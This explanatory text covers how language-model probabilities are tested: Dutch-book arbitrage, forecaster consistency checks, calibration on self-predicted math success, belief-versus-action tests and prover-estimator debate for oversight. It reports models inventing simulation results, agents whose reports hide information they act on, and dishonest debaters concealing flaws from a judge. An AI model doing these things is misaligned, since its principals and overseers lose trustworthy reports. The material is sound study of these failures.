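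## Testing AI systems for exploitable credences

No finite record of credences can violate the logical induction criterion, but a finite set of credences can be open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a trader a profit, and a computer can search for one. Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 0.6 and its negation 0.5. A trader can sell the model a one-dollar ticket on each for a total of $1.10, pay out $1 and keep 10 cents. The test uses imaginary bets and doesn't require anyone to know whether the claim is true.

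For a larger set of related claims, an evaluator lists every combination of true and false that logic allows. A program then searches for the purchases and sales with the best worst-case result across those combinations. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, limit the arbitrageur to one share in total, counting both purchases and sales, so that results for different sets are comparable. In the example, the arbitrageur would sell half a ticket on the claim and half on its negation, and gain 5 cents. This profit also measures how far the credences are from being coherent, since moving each by 0.05, to 0.55 and 0.45, is the smallest change that would make them coherent.

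In one trial, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a stock's next daily return would be in a range just below zero, and 0.3833 that it would be in a range just above. Its probability for the two ranges combined should have been the sum, 0.7833, but it was 0.8167. An arbitrageur could buy a third of a share in each of the separate ranges, sell a third of a share in the combined range, and gain 1.1 cents whatever the stock did.

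### Ten checks on forecasts

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues built an automated test of this kind in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). They collected questions about events in mid-2024, some from prediction platforms and some that a language model wrote from news articles. A language model then combined these questions into logically related sets, and the forecaster answered each question separately.

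The sets covered ten checks. For example, the probabilities of a claim and its negation should sum to 1, and two paraphrases should have the same probability. A claim can't be more probable than another claim it implies. Another check covers conditional probabilities. If a forecaster gives a candidate a 0.5 chance of nomination, and a 0.6 chance of election if nominated, it should give a 0.3 chance of both happening.

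Their arbitrageur trades with an automated dealer that raises a price as people buy and lowers it as they sell, so each further share is less profitable. The arbitrageur gains only about 1 cent from credences of 0.6 and 0.5 in a claim and its negation. Credences of 0.89 and 0.01 are also off by 10 percentage points, but the arbitrageur gains almost 6 cents from them because a given error changes the odds more when a probability is close to 0 or 1. Paleka and colleagues counted a set of credences as failed if the arbitrageur could gain 1 cent or more.

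The tests covered GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three sizes of Llama 3.1 and several other models. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed the negation check on 58 percent of the question sets from prediction platforms and 52 percent of those from news articles. It did better on the implication check, failing on 27 and 18 percent respectively.

More consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate. Paleka and colleagues measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where lower is better. Over all ten checks, the correlation between the Brier score and the arbitrageur's profit was 0.62 on the platform questions and 0.49 on the news questions. For the conditional check alone, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.71. But for the negation check they were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the forecasters that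 were more consistent on negation were, if anything, less accurate.

Much of the overall correlation may only reflect that better models do better at everything. The models' error rates on a general college-level exam correlated with the same Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not much lower than the correlations for consistency.

Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to remove the arbitrage on certain consistency checks. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on those checks, but not reliably on others, and they were no more accurate. A forecaster could pass the negation and paraphrase checks simply by answering 50 percent to every question.

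### Newer models and separate chats

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In each of 100 cases, a model saw a stock's last 60 daily returns and answered 14 questions about the next day's return, each in a separate session. All 15 models gave answers that allowed a guaranteed profit, which averaged from 0.2 cents per share for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, dates from August 2025, so newer models aren't always more coherent.

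Their accuracy differed much less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. Still, the models ranked in nearly the same order on both measures, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

Small changes to the prompt had a large effect on how exploitable GPT-OSS-120B's answers were. The answers became more exploitable when the person asking mentioned that their phone battery was at 70 percent, and much more exploitable when the person said that their gut feeling about the probability was 70 percent. But when the model answered all 14 questions in a single query, the arbitrageur's profit fell almost to zero.

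*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) reports a similar pattern with questions about politics, economics and other news. When the models answered related questions in separate chats, more than half of the sets of answers were open to a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and probability rule. Within a single chat, the share fell to 10 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4.

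An evaluator could therefore pass or fail the same model by arranging the questions differently. The fairer arrangement depends on how people use the model. If an agent carries out a whole task in one context, its consistency within that context matters most. But if it books a trip for its principal in one session and cancels it in another because its credences have shifted for no reason, the principal loses money even though no arbitrageur is involved.

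Dragonevskiy (2026) argues in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* that some of this inconsistency comes from training models to predict text. Suppose half the authors in the training data assert a claim and the other half deny it, and 60 percent of those who assert it write formally, compared with 40 percent of those who deny it. A perfect predictor of this text would give the claim a probability of 0.6 after a formal question and 0.4 after an informal one. Both are correct predictions of what an author would write next. But the person asking may choose a style for reasons unrelated to the claim, and an arbitrageur can buy a share in the claim at 40 cents by asking informally and sell it at 60 cents by asking formally. More data of the same kind wouldn't remove the inconsistency, because the training rewards these predictions.

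### What a pass rules out

Passing the test shows that none of the trades tried could lock in a profit. Suppose exactly one of three suppliers will win a contract, and a model gives each a probability of 0.4. A trader who looks at two suppliers at a time finds nothing wrong, since their probabilities sum to 0.8 and the third supplier might win. Only a trader who looks at all three can profit from their probabilities summing to 1.2.

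Dragonevskiy defines classes of traders by how many claims they can combine in one bet. For any fixed number, a program can check all the bets in polynomial time. But checking a large set of claims for full coherence is NP-complete, so no fast general method is known. A practical test therefore has to limit its traders, much as the logical induction criterion does. Dragonevskiy cites logical induction as a precursor.

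The traders in these tests are also weaker because they must be guaranteed a profit from credences that the model holds at one time. The agent that skips its invoice checks would pass with credences of 0.05 in "the fast answer is wrong" and 0.95 in "the fast answer is right", although a trader who waits for the audits can keep profiting from it. Similarly, Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster certain that every stock would rise by 150 percent would be perfectly coherent.

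Training a model to resist arbitrageurs can encourage extreme confidence. Dragonevskiy trained small models, with up to 7 billion parameters, in this way. The profit arbitrageurs could make from a model's probabilities for a claim and its negation fell about a hundredfold, but half of the training runs ended in uninformative answers until Dragonevskiy added a term that rewarded calibration. The largest model was almost perfectly coherent, but it was also almost totally confident on most questions. A model that gives every claim a probability of 1 or 0 can easily be coherent, however often it is wrong.

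Because the tests ignore outcomes, they also work for questions that nobody can settle yet, or ever. Andrews and Sarkar applied theirs to stock returns ten years in the future. But the two agents that disagree about the novelist's diaries would both pass if each one's credences in "she would want them published" and "she would not" summed to 1.

### Confidence about work not yet done

Testing whether coherent credences are also accurate requires outcomes to compare them with. Mathematical problems are a good source because a model can state its confidence before attempting them. In August 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50 percent chance of settling (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*). The model gave a probability of success for each conjecture and then tried to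 settle them. Removing the conjectures that turned out to be already solved or badly stated left 87.

| Stated chance of success | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0 |

The model's stated chance of solving a problem averaged 61.7 percent, but it solved only nine problems, or 10.3 percent. Suppose a trader who knew no geometry had sold the model a ticket on each problem, priced at the model's stated chance and paying $1 if the model solved it. The trader would have collected about $53.67 and paid out $9.

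The probabilities were still useful for ranking the problems. In a random pair of one solved and one unsolved problem, the model had given the solved one the higher probability about 71 percent of the time. But an agent that used these probabilities to decide whether to attempt a problem would serve its principal badly. Suppose a solution is worth $1 and an attempt costs $0.30. The model's average credence implies an expected gain of $0.617 − $0.30 = $0.317 per attempt, but its actual success rate implies an expected loss of about $0.197.

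Khaitan and colleagues found that the model repeatedly mistook a plausible simplification for a full proof. For example, it put its chance of solving one problem at 90 percent, but reduced the problem to a set of inequalities that it couldn't prove. These forecasts concern the model's own success, not whether the conjectures are true. The model also made all of them before learning any results, so the finite error bounds for forecasters who get regular feedback don't apply.

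Filbry and colleagues studied a computational task in which models used experimental results to infer the class of an invented protein. In the hard version, no exact formula gives the probabilities, so models have to estimate them by simulation. Models that couldn't run code recognised that they needed a simulation, but some then reported the results of simulations they had never run. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code, it wrote a working simulation and its probabilities came close to the correct ones. Being unable to run a simulation excuses a model for not knowing the result, but not for treating an invented result as evidence.

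Better calibration doesn't seem to make a model's credences more coherent, so an evaluator has to test for both. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, found that models were less confident on the logically easier of two questions 31 percent of the time, and that common ways of improving calibration didn't change this. Calibration may also get worse after reinforcement learning, according to research cited in *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent.

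### Do models act on the probabilities they report?

Honest trying concerns the credences that an agent's choices depend on, which may differ from the ones it reports. Smolin and Wilder (2026) compared the two in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, a model answered 16 separate prompts, giving a probability in some and a decision in others.

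Several prompts presented the same choice in different ways. In some kidney cases, the model was told to order a test if the chance of disease was above one third. In others, it was told that missing a case was twice as bad as testing someone needlessly, or it was offered a bet that won two points if the patient had the disease and lost one point otherwise. In all three versions, the model should order the test or accept the bet if its credence that the patient has the disease is above one third.

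The strongest models behaved much as if they had a single credence for each case. Their stated probabilities alone gave over 90 percent of the predictive power that Smolin and Wilder could get from all the other responses together. GPT-5.6 Terra also acted at close to the correct thresholds, regardless of how the prompt described the choice. When the prompt described the choice as a bet, weaker models often needed a higher probability before they would act.

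In the invoice example, an agent with a low credence in an error makes the same choices as an agent that cares little about errors. It helps if the principal states how bad an error is. Suppose the agent then reports a 30 percent chance of an error but acts as if the chance were 5 percent. It is either misreporting its credence or disregarding what the principal said. The mismatch doesn't show which, but an honest agent would do neither.

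*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that doesn't require knowing the agent's goals. Suppose a model reports a 30 percent chance of disease for each of 200 patients and orders further tests for 100 of them. Of those 100, 45 have the disease, compared with 15 of the other 100. The reports are perfectly calibrated, since 60 of the 200 patients are ill. But the model's choices show that it could tell the two groups apart, so its reports left out information it had. In simplified diagnosis tasks, Yamin and colleagues found such discrepancies in the models they tested, though the discrepancies were small in the strongest models.

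Because the test allows for any goals, it can't detect every false report. An agent whose real estimates were always a sixth of its reported estimates would pass, because it would act like an agent that believed the reports but cared less about errors. A pass shows that the reports could be sincere, but not that the agent has good motives.

Models may be worse at predicting their own behavior. In *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025), a study of consumer demand, a model's stated probabilities of making certain choices differed markedly from those implied by the choices it made.

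An agent may also lack a single stable credence to report. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, then asked for a probability several times after each round of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences in the reasoning. The credence behind a decision may therefore exist only in the session that produced the decision, so a test in another session could miss it.

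### Letting an opponent choose the questions

In all these tests, an evaluator chooses the questions, so a convenient belief could survive because nobody asked about it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol that instead rewards a second AI for finding bad estimates. The protocol is a form of debate, in which two AIs argue before a human judge about a question too complex for the judge to answer alone.

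In an older form of debate, one system breaks its argument into smaller claims and the other chooses one to challenge. They repeat this with the challenged claim until they reach one that the judge can check. A dishonest debater can defeat this method by hiding a flaw where neither side can find it. For example, suppose the dishonest debater says that a large number is prime when it is the product of two primes, and offers as proof ten claims that it has no factor in each of ten ranges up to its square root. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, so one of the ten claims must be false. But finding out which one means finding the factor, which may be too hard for either debater. The honest debater has to guess, and will usually challenge a true claim.

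In the new protocol, a prover called Alice breaks down the argument, and an estimator called Bob assigns probabilities to the claims. Bob can give each of the ten claims a probability of 0.9 and still be certain they aren't all true. Alice must then choose a claim and say whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. If she says that 0.9 is too low for a claim picked at random, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once, for an average of zero. She can profit only if she knows more than Bob about where the flaw is.

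Until the last round, Alice's gains depend on whether Bob is consistent. Suppose Bob gave a claim a probability of 0.6, and Alice said this was too low. She then breaks the claim into parts, and Bob's probabilities for the parts imply 0.8 for the whole. Alice gains 0.2 on average, multiplied by a factor that grows each round, as if she had bought the claim at 60 cents and sold it at 80. If she had said that 0.6 was too high, she would have lost the same amount. In the last round, human judgment replaces Bob's probabilities. Alice also gets a reward at the start that is larger the more probable Bob considers her answer, and Bob's reward is always the negative of hers.

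Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees for a debate with d levels of claims below the original question. Both depend on a number ρ, which measures how sensitive the arguments are to errors in their parts.

- If Alice can answer every claim in a suitably stable argument correctly, she has a strategy that earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does.
- For any strategy that Alice uses, there is a Bob that limits her average reward to her share of correct answers times 1/ρ^(d+1), plus a small margin η. This holds even if her arguments are unstable or hide their flaws.

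With ρ = 4 and d = 2, Alice earns at least 1/64 if she is honest, while Bob can limit her to 0.7/64 plus η if she is right 70 percent of the time. Honesty therefore earns her more when η is less than 0.3/64, and Bob can make η smaller by using more computation.

An argument is ρ-stable if errors with probability at most ε in each part can change the conclusion with probability at most ρ × ε. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most do. This claim is stable with ρ = 4, so if each study has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that the majority changes is at most 20 percent. A proof with ten steps that must all be right has a ρ of 10, and its chance of failing can reach 50 percent. If Alice knows only unstable arguments for a true answer, she may lose anyway, because the protocol can't tell them from false ones. (The first version of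 the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers found and fixed the error, and joined as authors.)

The limit on Bob's computation relative to Alice's grows quickly with the number of claims per round. One factor in it is 512 for three claims and more than a billion for ten. The theorem also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. Its proof adjusts Bob's probabilities using the true answers, which nobody could compute in practice, so training would have to find such a Bob some other way.

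The requirement on Bob's estimates is close to the logical induction criterion. Bob has to give probabilities from which a limited opponent can't profit by more than a small amount, but he doesn't have to know which claims are true. Bob also needs more computation than that opponent, as a logical inductor does.

But a logical inductor withstands every efficiently computable trader with one set of prices, whereas the debate theorem provides a different Bob for each Alice. A Bob trained against one prover might lose to another that looked for different mistakes. The theorem does limit Bob's average loss in a debate of fixed length, which the criterion does not. That average is over a fixed distribution of questions, so the limit doesn't guarantee any particular estimate or cover new kinds of question.

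The theorem also assumes that the human judge's answers are correct. If Alice and Bob debated whether the novelist would have wanted her diaries published, they would eventually reach claims that the judge could only guess at. Bob would then learn to predict the judge's guesses, and Alice could profit only where he predicted them badly.
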